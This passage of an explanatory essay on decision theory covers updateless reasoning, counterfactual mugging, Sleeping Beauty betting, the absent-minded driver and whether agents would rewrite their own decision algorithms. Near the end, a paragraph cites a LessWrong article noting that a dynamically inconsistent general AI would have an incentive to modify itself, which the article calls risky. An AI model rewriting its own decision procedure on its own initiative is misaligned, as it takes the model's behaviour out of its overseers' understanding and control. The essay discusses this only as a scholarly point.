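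Nobody can check what the mother would have done on tails, and only her own sense of fairness depends on it. Omega knows what the agent would have done and bases its payment on that. So the objection to empty promises is stronger against the mother, or the Ellsberg bettor, than against someone who pays Omega.

### Changing the earlier ranking instead

Changing the earlier preference can also resolve a conflict with a later one. In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, Hill (2013) argues that economists have drawn the decision tree incorrectly. A plan covers the news an agent expects, so consistency should concern only that news. Suppose the Ellsberg bettor thinks she may hear "blue", "not blue" or nothing. She might prefer red after "not blue" and green-or-blue after hearing nothing. Her earlier preference for green-or-blue then agrees with one of her later preferences, which Hill counts as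 enough for consistency.

An agent with Ellsberg's preferences cannot avoid inconsistency this way if she is sure that she will hear either "blue" or "not blue". Hill proves that she is then consistent only if her beliefs satisfy a condition called rectangularity, which rules out Ellsberg's pattern of choices.

Rectangularity requires the agent to allow every combination of a chance of blue that she considers possible and a chance of red, given "not blue", that she considers possible. In the urn, there might be no blue balls, and there might be no green balls among those that aren't blue. If she must allow both at once, she must allow that all 90 balls are red, although she knows that only 30 are. Green-or-blue then has a worst-case value of $0 and red-or-blue has one of $30, so she prefers red-or-blue from the start. She avoids the conflict only by disregarding what she knows about the number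 of red balls.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain why the plan and the later choice can differ. They treat worst-case choice as a game against a bookie who sets the probabilities. If the bookie has to set them before the news arrives, the agent should follow the plan that is best in the worst case, and conditioning on the news can lead her to the wrong choice. If he may set them afterward, she should condition. The Ellsberg bettor plans as if she faced the first bookie and then bets as if she faced the second. Under rectangularity, conditioning gives the right answer against either bookie. Their analysis gives her a reason to keep her plan, because the urn's contents are fixed before the draw.

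Sometimes, though, the plan itself looks wrong. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, by the economists Cheaheon Lim and Yechan Park, examines statistical rules that are optimal before the data come in but that researchers may want to abandon afterwards. One such rule, for choosing between two treatments, minimises the largest possible shortfall in expected results compared with always giving the better one (statisticians call this minimax regret).

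Suppose a fair coin decides which treatment each of 1,100 patients in a trial gets. By a very unlikely chance, only 100 get the new treatment, and 99 of them recover. Of the 1,000 who get the old treatment, 550 recover. The rule compares how far each group's recoveries exceed half its size. The new treatment scores 99 − 50 = 49 and the old one scores 550 − 500 = 50, so the rule selects the old treatment. Yet the recovery rates are 99% for the new treatment and 55% for the old one, and the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points.

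Lim and Park show that an agent can justify following the rule here only if its prior makes it certain that the two true recovery rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, in one direction or the other. The observed rates differ by 44 points, and few doctors would carry out the plan on the basis of such a prior.

A fair coin would almost never produce such a lopsided split, so the rule's recommendation for that case hardly affects its average performance. But Lim and Park find less extreme disagreements that occur more often, especially when recovery rates are close to 0% or 100%. In another example, a policymaker has two earlier studies, and the optimal rule ignores the one whose population is less similar to her own. If the ignored study shows a very large benefit and the other a tiny, insignificant harm, the rule rejects the policy. It does so even though the ignored study still points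 to a benefit after a generous allowance for the difference between populations.

Their remedy is for the researcher to rank rules in advance by the standard she will use once she has the data, averaged over the data she expects to see. They identify this with sophisticated choice in Strotz's sense. She becomes consistent because she now defers to her later judgement when she makes the earlier ranking.

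Lim and Park think the later standard is sometimes the one at fault. When a researcher drops a minimax-regret rule for a conventional significance test, which is often even more cautious, they fault the test. An inconsistency shows that her two standards disagree, but she needs some other reason to decide which one to change.

### From consistency to updatelessness

Suppose an agent hears the rules of Omega's game before the toss and ranks the plan of paying highest. If she is dynamically consistent in the economists' sense, she must still be willing to pay after tails. But if she counts only outcomes that are still possible, refusing is better by $100. So her preferences are not separable. Given how she ranked the plans beforehand, consistency requires her to weigh the $10,000 even though she can no longer win it.

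It does not follow that she is updateless. Two agents might both see the coin land tails. One heard the rules before the toss and resolved to pay. The other first hears them now, as in Nesov's original case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and the philosophers David Gauthier and Michael Bratman hold that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later. On this view, the agent who resolved to pay has a reason to pay that the newcomer lacks. The newcomer never made a plan or ranked the policies, so refusing is not inconsistent with any earlier plan or ranking of hers.

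An updateless agent pays in both situations. Consistency implies this only if we add the premise that an agent should follow the plan she would have ranked best, even if she never considered it. This premise is easy to overlook in the economists' formulas. Wakker's resolute agent lists every strategy, picks the one with the best overall prospects and follows it, and the calculation doesn't show whether she did this before or after the news. But Wakker was asking how someone's existing preferences should change with news. He didn't argue that a person must follow a ranking she never made.

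Even an agent who did make a plan may have chosen it by a different standard from an updateless agent's. The resolute bettor who sticks to green maximises worst-case value, while an updateless agent maximises expected utility under a prior. A resolute agent may also have learned things before she adopted her plan, and she judges it by what she believed then, whereas an updateless agent uses the prior she held before any of the observations in question. The implication does hold in the other direction, because an agent who always follows the ex ante optimal policy, with the same prior and utilities throughout, never departs from the plan she ranks best by that prior.

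If consistency means only carrying out the plan one adopts, sophisticated choice achieves it without weighing outcomes that can no longer happen. A sophisticated agent who hears the rules before the toss foresees that she will refuse to pay after tails. Unless she can buy a binding contract, she therefore excludes paying from the plans she considers. After tails she refuses, as she planned, and ignores the $10,000 because she can no longer get it.

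The sophisticated bettor violates McClennen's requirement that a series of choices lead to the same outcome as a single choice. That requirement, together with carrying out the plan one adopts, yields resolute choice, so a defender of resolute choice needs an argument for it. McClennen argues that resolute agents do better, as the resolute bettor does by getting $60 where the sophisticated one gets $45. Following the philosopher David Velleman, Verbeek doubts that results can settle the matter, because choosing a decision method for its results already relies on some standard of rationality, and the two sides disagree about that standard. The sophisticated bettor can add that the $60 was never open to her because she would not have bet on green, though the resolute bettor does bet on green with the same urn and the same information.

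## Can beliefs about being simulated make an updating agent consistent?

An updateful agent refuses to pay Omega because she is certain that the coin landed tails. But Omega has to predict her answer, and it might do this by running a copy of her, telling the copy that the coin landed tails, and seeing whether the copy pays. If the copy's experience is exactly like hers, she can't be sure that she isn't the copy. This doubt may give her a reason to pay even though she still updates in the ordinary way.

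### Paying because one may be the copy

Suppose that if the coin lands tails, Omega tells the real agent "tails" and asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega runs one copy of her, tells the copy "tails", asks the copy for $100, and gives the real agent $10,000 if the copy pays. Exactly one person hears "tails" either way, so an agent who hears it learns nothing about the coin and assigns a probability of one half to being the copy.

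If she is the copy, paying causes the real agent to receive $10,000. If she is the real agent, paying causes a loss of $100. By CDT, paying is then better than refusing by

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

which is what the paying policy was worth before the toss. EDT gives the same figure. She would still pay if her probability of being the copy were only a little above 1%.

Cooper and colleagues trace this idea to several writers since 2005, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who applied it to Newcomb's problem. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the real chooser or the predictor's simulation should take one box even by CDT, because doing so raises her expected payoff by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

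According to LessWrong's article on updateless decision theory, a follower of CDT who ignores the possibility that she is the copy wants to commit to paying if she can do so before Omega scans her, but not after the scan, even if she hasn't yet heard how the coin landed.

The argument works only if the agent could be the copy. If Omega predicted her choice from a personality test, the test would contain no one deciding whether to pay, so she couldn't be in it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with anything that is certain to act as she does, whatever it is made of, but this is a much stronger claim than saying she can't tell herself from a perfect duplicate.

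The copy must also care about the real agent. It will never spend the $10,000, so if it wanted money only for itself, it would have no reason to pay. Suppose the agent, when she is the copy, values each dollar the real agent receives at *c* dollars. Paying is then worth $5,000*c* − $50, so she pays if *c* is above 0.01. Cooper and colleagues build this concern into their model by using a single utility function for the final outcome, whether the copy or the real agent is choosing.

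Finally, the argument requires Omega to deceive the copy by telling it "tails" when the coin landed heads. Someone who keeps Nesov's stipulation that Omega is honest can reply that the agent knows she isn't the copy, so the argument doesn't apply.

### Halfers, thirders and their bets

The agent's probability of being a copy is harder to settle when the number of copies depends on chance. The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? Halfers answer 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of awakenings follow heads.

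Cooper and colleagues show that a less reliable predictor can create the same problem. Their predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, the predictor runs a copy of the agent and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. This makes the predictor right 75% of the time. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the copy, and a thirder assigns 1/3.

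With $1,000,000 at stake, thirders and halfers both take one box, but they can choose differently when the prize is smaller. If the opaque box might hold $2,500, planning to take one box is worth $1,875 and planning to take both is worth $1,625. Using CDT, a thirder calculates that taking one box is better by 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $167. A halfer calculates that it is worse by $125, and so takes both boxes, contrary to the best plan.

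The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. Conitzer (2015) sets out the gains and losses in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet, on tails | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's bet, on heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet, on heads | No bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who follows CDT considers each bet fair, so she is willing to accept them all. A halfer who follows EDT turns down the bets on heads. If the coin landed tails, accepting now means she also accepts on the other day, so she weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 20. A thirder who follows CDT also turns down the bets on heads, because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads.

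According to Conitzer, the philosopher Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that neither of these two combinations is open to a Dutch book in problems where Beauty always has the same information on waking. Both accept a repeated bet exactly when

Σ P(*W*) × *N*(*W*) × *X*(*W*) > 0,

where P(*W*) is the prior probability of a possible world, *N*(*W*) is the number of awakenings in it, and *X*(*W*) is what one bet pays there. A causal thirder includes the number of awakenings in her probabilities, and an evidential halfer includes it in her payoffs. A causal halfer leaves it out, and an evidential thirder counts it twice.

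Betting arguments therefore can't settle what Beauty should believe until we know how she should choose. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing on this basis, replying to Hitchcock that causal decision theory is the wrong theory for Beauty.

### The absent-minded driver

Memory loss can also make an agent abandon a plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

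If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

He sets off and comes to an exit. Of every three drivers who follow this plan and reach the first exit, two go on to reach the second, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first (this is the thirder's way of counting). He now reconsiders, and asks what would happen if he continued with some new probability *q* here and at any later exit. His expected payoff would be

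3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*).

The old plan scores 1.6 by this formula, but *q* = 1/3 scores 1.8, so he wants to exit more often than he planned. His tastes haven't changed, and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. If he reasons this way, the only probability of continuing that he won't want to revise is 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 as judged from the bar.

The conflict disappears if he reconsiders only his choice at this exit and assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other. Exiting then gives him an expected 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives him an expected 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so it is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He is therefore indifferent and can randomise as he planned. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent who reconsiders in this way never has a reason to depart from an optimal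 plan in such problems.

His theory of self-locating belief also matters. A halfer keeps the probabilities he gave in the bar to the three ways the trip could end, and divides each equally between the exits he would reach on that trip. If he follows the plan, he therefore gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit.

| How he counts | What he assumes about the other exit | What he wants to do |
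|---|---|---|
| Thirder | His choice there is fixed by the plan | Keep to the plan |
| Thirder | He will do the same at any later exit | Continue with probability 1/3 |
| Halfer | His choice there is fixed by the plan | Continue for certain |
| Halfer | He does the same at both, including one he has passed | Keep to the plan |

Only the first row (thirding with CDT) and the last row (halfing with EDT) preserve the plan, and they match the combinations in Briggs's proof. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats these pairings as two natural alternatives to choosing the ex ante optimal policy directly.

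Piccione and Rubinstein find some appeal in both ways of treating the other exit and don't think either is always right. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but that there is no inconsistency between them.

An agent can also pass the one-choice-at-a-time test with a bad plan. Piccione and Rubinstein describe someone who chooses twice and forgets the first choice. If the two choices have to match, she may stay with an inferior pair because changing either one alone would make things worse. The agent choosing between $10 and $20 under Dai's first procedure had the same problem.

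### A Dutch book against evidential reasoners

Briggs's proof covers only cases in which Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer found that when her information varies, an evidential reasoner can lose money for certain, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

In his version, Beauty always wakes on both days, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. A first coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, a bookie offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin comes up "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin came up "opposite".

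| | Second coin: "grey" | Second coin: "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets on waking | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. The rooms could be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Each possibility includes one white awakening, so halfers and thirders should both give each a probability of 1/3. The probability that the second coin came up "opposite" is therefore 2/3. Under CDT, the new bet pays 22 on average and costs 24, so she refuses it.

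A follower of EDT reasons that she would make the same choice in a black room, since the setup is symmetric between the two colours. If the second coin came up "opposite", she bets on both days and gains 18. If it came up "grey", she bets once and loses 24. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts. She also accepted the first bet, which had an expected gain of 1, so she loses 2 overall.

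Her reasoning goes wrong because she counts only some of the occasions when she might bet in a black room. When she sees white, she rules out "black then grey", the only case where a bet in a black room loses. If she had judged whole policies before the experiment, by the same evidential standard, she would have counted this case too. A policy of accepting the later bets has an expected loss of 3, so an updateless follower of EDT takes the first bet and refuses the others.

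Beauty could escape this argument by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. The argument also works if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms. The bookie needs no information that she lacks, and she could know his whole strategy in advance and still accept his bets.

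Conitzer removes the memory loss by replacing Beauty with two women who think alike and share a bank account. He acknowledges that a joint loss less clearly shows either of them to be irrational. He also notes that the argument doesn't seem to extend to ordinary cases in which a choice is evidence about a predictor or a brain lesion, so it doesn't affect much of EDT. But it does mean that an updating agent can't rely on EDT and a theory of self-locating belief to stay consistent in every problem with copies.

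### How far CDT can follow the best plan

Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT does better. In their model, an agent chooses a policy, which may be random, and other parts of the world, called dependants, respond to it. A dependant might be a predictor or a twin, and a dependence function gives its probability of taking each action for every policy the agent could have. CDT allows a policy if an agent who expects to follow it has no better act available. Cooper and colleagues look for self-locating beliefs under which CDT allows the policy with the highest expected utility beforehand, where expected utility is calculated evidentially.

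One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora makes her choice twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does.

Dorothea thinks that Theodora tends to act as she does but is more indecisive. One way to model this is that, at each choice, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, follows the majority five times out of six, and otherwise does the opposite. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea, as a thirder, assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. CDT allows her three policies.

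| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected utility beforehand |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 2.08 |
| about 36% | about 1.68 |
| about 88% | about 2.19 |

The last is the ex ante optimal policy, but the second is the worst policy she could have chosen. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in general, CDT with these beliefs allows a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would improve its ex ante expected utility to first order. The best policy always meets this condition, but so do some policies that are only locally best and some that are locally worst.

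The simulation model fits a dependant exactly only if the dependence function could come from running the agent a fixed number of times and reacting to the results. Functions that meet this condition can approximate any other continuous function increasingly well, and as they do, some policies that CDT allows in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original problem.

The most general method, generalised generalised thirding, needs no simulations. The agent assigns a probability to being each dependant, weighted by how strongly that dependant's behaviour responds to small changes in her policy. CDT then allows the ex ante optimal policy whenever the dependence functions are differentiable. But infinitely many sets of weights would work, and the agent cannot tell from anything she observes which to use. She takes the weights from the same dependence function that a planner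 uses to rank policies, so it is doubtful whether they express a belief about where she is.

### Predictors that do not run copies

Even this method fails with a predictor who reacts to the smallest chance of an act. An agent has a bottle of wine. Drinking it is worth 1 to her if it is safe and −100 if it is poisoned, and leaving it is worth 0. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if there was any chance that she would drink it. The best policy is never to drink.

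Suppose she expects to follow that policy. The wine is then safe, and if she is the real agent, drinking it would gain her 1. If she is somehow in the predictor's place, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent will leave the bottle alone. So if she gives any probability to being the real agent, she should drink according to CDT. Cooper and colleagues prove that the same result follows from every theory of self-locating belief that allows her to be the real agent and gives no probability to situations that her policy makes impossible.

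This predictor's reaction jumps from one extreme to the other as soon as her chance of drinking rises above zero. A predictor that ran copies of her could not behave like this, because someone who would drink one time in a million would almost certainly abstain in all of a thousand trial runs. This predictor must therefore know her policy in some other way.

A predictor who does run a copy can also cause problems if the copy and the real agent can't randomise independently. Suppose the agent can either pay $1 to take one of two boxes or take neither and pay nothing. If the copy takes a box, the predictor puts $3 in the other one. If the copy takes neither, the predictor puts the $3 in a box at random. An agent who always picks the same box as her copy loses $1, so her best policy is to take neither. But if she expects to do that, each box has a 50% chance of holding the $3, and CDT favours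 paying $1 for one.

If a predictor actually runs copies of an agent, and the copies share her goals, self-locating beliefs can achieve much of what updatelessness was meant to achieve. She can keep updating, follow CDT, and still find the best plan acceptable when she has to act. But CDT also allows other policies, so she needs a way to choose the best one. The obvious way is to compare their expected utilities beforehand, which is how an updateless agent chooses.

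This approach is strained when the predictor makes no copies, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. With Greene's figures, the driver rescues 90% of travellers who would pay and 10% of those who would not. He would get the same results if he ran a copy of the traveller 80% of the time and guessed at random otherwise. On that model, a traveller who reaches home and means to pay should think there is a 47% chance that she is the driver's copy, and she would gladly pay the $1,000. But the driver only looked at her face and listened to her promise. He ran no copy of her, so she has no ordinary reason to doubt that she is home. An updateless traveller can pay even when she is certain that she is home.

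## Would an agent that updates make itself updateless?

An updating agent who is sure she isn't a copy can also avoid the conflict by changing how she makes decisions. The traveller in the desert hired a lawyer to force one payment, but if she could rewrite her own way of choosing, she could settle every such case at once. If an updating agent would make this change by her own standards, defenders of updating have a problem, because the criticism then follows from their own theory. But how much she would want to change depends on when she gets the chance.

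### Rules that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so one can use a decision rule to choose among decision rules. Meacham turns this into a test using his comprehensive strategies, each of which lists an act for every decision problem. Given an agent's probabilities and utilities, a rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers act on are among those that score highest under that rule.

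Meacham doesn't expect any decision rule to pass the test for every agent. Suppose someone knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. She would rather commit to a bet on heads now than trust her later judgement. Someone who expects her values to change has a similar reason to distrust her later choices. Neither agent objects to her decision rule. Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who expect to condition on what they learn, keep the same utilities and follow the rule without error.

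EDT fails even so. When Newcomb's boxes are transparent, its followers take both whatever they see, although EDT itself ranks the updateless policy higher before they look. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a follower would give up to $979,010 beforehand to stop using EDT in this problem. CDT fails in the case of Satan's Apple, where its followers take every piece, although by CDT a strategy of stopping after a hundred is far better. (Both rules pass if the agent can bind herself, so anyone who accepts the Binding Principle will excuse them.)

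Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that no rule that fails such a test can be correct. A rule that fails implies that an agent may not rationally use it. If the rule were correct, that implication would be true, and it would be irrational to use the correct account of rationality. But using that account can't be irrational for an ideal agent, so the rule is not correct. Passing the test doesn't show that a rule is correct, since a rule that permits every act also permits its own use.

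Pettigrew prefers this test to money pumps, which show only that a rule does badly in one series of choices, not how it does elsewhere. A lecture handout, *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025), gives the example of a very risk-averse agent who turns down two bets on opposite sides of a tennis match, although accepting both would have gained her £1 for certain. But she was just as likely to be offered two bets on the same player, which she also thinks too risky. When she considers both possibilities together, she still prefers to decline every bet.

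An agent who maximises expected utility can pass the test in ordinary cases. Suppose she thinks a player has an even chance of winning, and she will be offered a bet that pays £10 if the player wins, at a random price between £0 and £10. She buys at any price below £5, which gains her £1.25 on average. A limit of £4 or £6 would gain her only £1.20, so she would also choose the £5 limit in advance. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, find that expected utility theory in Savage's form always passes.

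Savage's form assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on the agent's act, which excludes Newcomb's problem. Pettigrew raises the worry that every theory designed for problems where the state does depend on the act may fail the test. If so, either all these theories are wrong or the test is too demanding for such problems. Meacham thinks his own cohesive rules pass, but he cautions that he defined the test for rules that use only the agent's current probabilities and utilities, and one of his rules uses her initial ones.

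### Wishing for a different algorithm

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) makes a similar argument about agents who can rewrite themselves. He calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is in this position, since she wishes she would choose differently later.

Suppose a follower of CDT expects to face Newcomb's problem and can rewrite her algorithm before the predictor examines her. If she rewrites it to take one box, she causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. She gets only $1,000 if she leaves it alone, so by CDT she should rewrite it. But if she first thinks about the problem after the predictor has filled the boxes, she sees no reason to change and takes both.

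A defender of CDT can deny that she is inconsistent, because her preferences never change. At both times she would rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000, and she commits early only to influence the predictor. McClennen described a game with the same feature. Row moves first and Column second, and Column always gets 1 more by playing tough. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If Column could commit to playing gently, Row would take the risk, and they would get 4 and 3. Column would pay for that commitment without expecting any change of mind.

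Yudkowsky replies that Row may need to see proof of a commitment, whereas Newcomb's predictor foresees a spontaneous choice just as well. People who decide at the last moment to take one box do as well as people who committed years before. He calls a problem time-invariant if an agent who performs a given act gets the same outcome no matter when she decided on it, so she gains nothing by paying to decide early. A causal theorist will object that only the early decider causes the million to be in the box.

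Yudkowsky answers this objection with a case in which EDT has the same trouble. In Newcomb's Soda, experimenters secretly give each subject one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and its drinkers later receive $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla, and its drinkers receive nothing. Each subject then picks an ice cream, and anyone who picks vanilla gets an extra $1,000. For each flavour, 90% of the subjects who pick it drank the matching soda.

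When a follower of EDT picks, she values chocolate at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so she eats chocolate. If she could commit before drinking, her commitment would be no evidence about which soda she would get. Chocolate would then be worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, so she would commit to vanilla.

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Soda |
|---|---|---|
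| CDT, at the time of choice | Both boxes | Vanilla |
| EDT, at the time of choice | One box | Chocolate |
| Either theory, committing early enough | One box | Vanilla |

Followers of either theory would commit themselves to the same two choices, but without a commitment, followers of each theory make only one of them. Yudkowsky put the two problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, one after first saying chocolate. Four people are too few to prove much, but their answers show that the pair of choices can seem natural to someone who has learned neither theory.

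A follower of EDT could excuse her change of mind about the ice cream by saying that the same choice is different news before and after the soda. Yudkowsky thinks that if we reject this excuse, we should also reject the causal theorist's excuse that the same choice has different effects before and after the prediction. But a causal theorist never thought news was a good reason to choose anything, so she can reject the first excuse and keep the second.

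### When a wish to change is no criticism

Sometimes an agent should want a different algorithm even though nothing is wrong with her own. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that offers a parent a box with $1,000, labelled A, and a box with $2,000, labelled B. It will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save the child isn't enough, because the superintelligence can read the parent's thoughts. A parent who could rewrite her algorithm should do so, but this doesn't make alphabetical order a rational way to choose.

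He therefore limits the criticism to problems he calls decision-determined, in which the agent's outcome depends only on what she chooses in the decisions she actually faces. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor treats everyone who would take one box alike, whatever their reasons. CDT does as well as any rule in a narrower class of problems, where nothing responds to the agent's choice until she has acted.

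The philosopher James Joyce defended CDT with a dialogue in which Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and Irene refuses it and becomes rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were more like Irene, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, which included a million dollars, and that this doesn't make Irene's choice a good one. Yudkowsky answers that the only thing Rachel would need in common with Irene is that she would leave the $1,000 behind. This is a good reply to the charge that the predictor is prejudiced against causal theorists, but Rachel can still say that by the time she chooses, nothing she does will give her Irene's options.

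Counterfactual mugging falls outside Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem. If the coin lands heads, Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done after tails, a decision she never faces. Someone could therefore accept his criticism of CDT in Newcomb's problem and still see nothing wrong with refusing to pay Omega.

### When the agent gets the chance

An agent who hears of Omega's game early enough may still want to commit to paying. LessWrong's article on updateless decision theory explains what she would choose at different times, if she ignores the possibility that she is Omega's copy. The table shows how much better or worse paying is than refusing, by her own theory.

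| When she can commit herself | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega copies her | Pay (+$4,950) | Pay (+$4,950) |
| After the copy, before she learns how the coin landed | Refuse (−$50) | Pay (+$4,950) |
| After she learns that it landed tails | Refuse (−$100) | Refuse (−$100) |

Before Omega copies the agent, committing to pay causes the copy to pay as well, so CDT favours it. Afterwards, she can no longer affect the copy, and committing only gives her an even chance of losing $100. If she follows EDT, her choice is still evidence about the copy's, so she will commit at any point until she learns that the coin landed tails. As noted on LessWrong, this assumes she believes the two choices are correlated, which EDT does not require.

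EDT has the same limit when the boxes are transparent. According to *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a follower of EDT can commit to taking one box only if she understands the whole situation, and has a chance to commit, before she learns what the boxes contain. Meacham considers someone who has known the contents for as long as she has had beliefs. This person would take both boxes even if she could bind herself, because she never expected that taking one would make her rich.

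An agent could also prepare for games she hasn't heard of. Suppose a follower of EDT adopts a general rule on Monday: from now on, she will do whatever she would commit to if she judged by Monday's beliefs. On Friday, Omega tells her about the game and says that a coin tossed on Wednesday landed tails. She pays, because on Monday she gave heads a probability of one half. But if she had watched the coin land tails on Sunday, she would refuse. She is updateless about what she learns after Monday, and she keeps everything she had learned by then. (Monday's beliefs may of course be poor ones to judge by for the rest of her life.)

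A follower of CDT would make a more limited change. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor she would write to face Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the predictor examines it, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what kind of successor she would write. It takes one box only when the predictor's knowledge results from the new code, so it would still take both if the forecast were made next week from an old scan of the original agent. Any further agents the successor writes follow the same rule.

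Suppose she expects ten Newcomb problems with a perfect predictor, which has already made its forecasts for four of them by studying her. Her successor takes one box in the other six problems and both boxes in these four, for a total of $6,004,000. Without a successor, she would get $10,000, and an agent who had been updateless from the start would get $10,000,000. She knows all this when she writes the code. But the code can't change the four forecasts, so by CDT, a successor that took one box in those problems would get $4,000 less.

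LessWrong describes an updateless agent as one who behaves as if she had made every commitment she would have liked to make, without having to think of them all in advance. Yudkowsky's imaginary agent Gloria works this way on decision-determined problems. She makes whichever choice leads to the best results for people who make it. If she and a follower of CDT both hear about Newcomb's problem before the prediction, they do equally well, because he can commit himself. If they hear about it only after the predictor has filled the boxes, she gets the million and he doesn't, and by then CDT gives him no reason to become like her.

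The argument from self-modification therefore supports less than full updatelessness. A critic might say it is arbitrary for every successor to treat the moment of the first rewrite as special. A causal theorist can reply that this is when the rewrite could begin to have effects, and a follower of EDT can reply that she commits herself based on the evidence she has when she gets the chance.

### Rational to choose, likely to adopt, wise to build

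There are three separate questions here: whether it is rational to choose without updating, whether updating agents would adopt this way of choosing, and whether a designer should build agents that choose this way. Someone can answer no to the first and yes to the other two.

An agent that updates would make herself updateless only if she can change herself, foresees the problems she will face, and has the chance to change before they arise. The benefits of changing must also outweigh the drawbacks, and she must care more about results than about how she reaches them. Yudkowsky describes a follower of CDT who is so proud of his clear thinking that no sum of money could persuade him to give it up. This agent is reflectively consistent, but only because he values his own algorithm for its own sake.

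A LessWrong article applies the question to AI systems. A general AI would have to analyse its own behaviour and that of any successor it built. If it were dynamically inconsistent, it would have an incentive to modify itself, which the article describes as inherently risky.

The philosopher Fullhart rejects the assumption that a theory of rationality must be wrong if it is self-defeating, meaning that people who follow it bring about avoidable outcomes that are bad by the theory's own aims. He argues that such a theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. With this defence, Rachel could make herself into a one-boxer tomorrow and still think that she will choose irrationally when she faces the boxes, like the parent who learns to choose alphabetically. She would reject Pettigrew's premise that using the correct account of rationality can never be irrational,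 because a predictor may reward people for not using it.

Which agent a designer should build depends mostly on what will happen to the agent once it exists. A designer who follows CDT and expects predictors to examine the finished agent should build one that takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, even if the boxes are transparent. A designer who favours updateless choice would build the same agent for these problems. The two designers would disagree only about predictors who had already gathered their information, perhaps by studying the designer.

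*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that academic decision theorists and writers on LessWrong disagree largely because they ask different questions. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks the two groups disagree partly about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. This difference may explain why they talk past each other about Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist can call taking both boxes rational and still build a machine that takes only one. But it doesn't settle what an agent should do when Omega asks her for $100 and she has never had a chance to change herself.

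## Which earlier beliefs should the plan be judged by?

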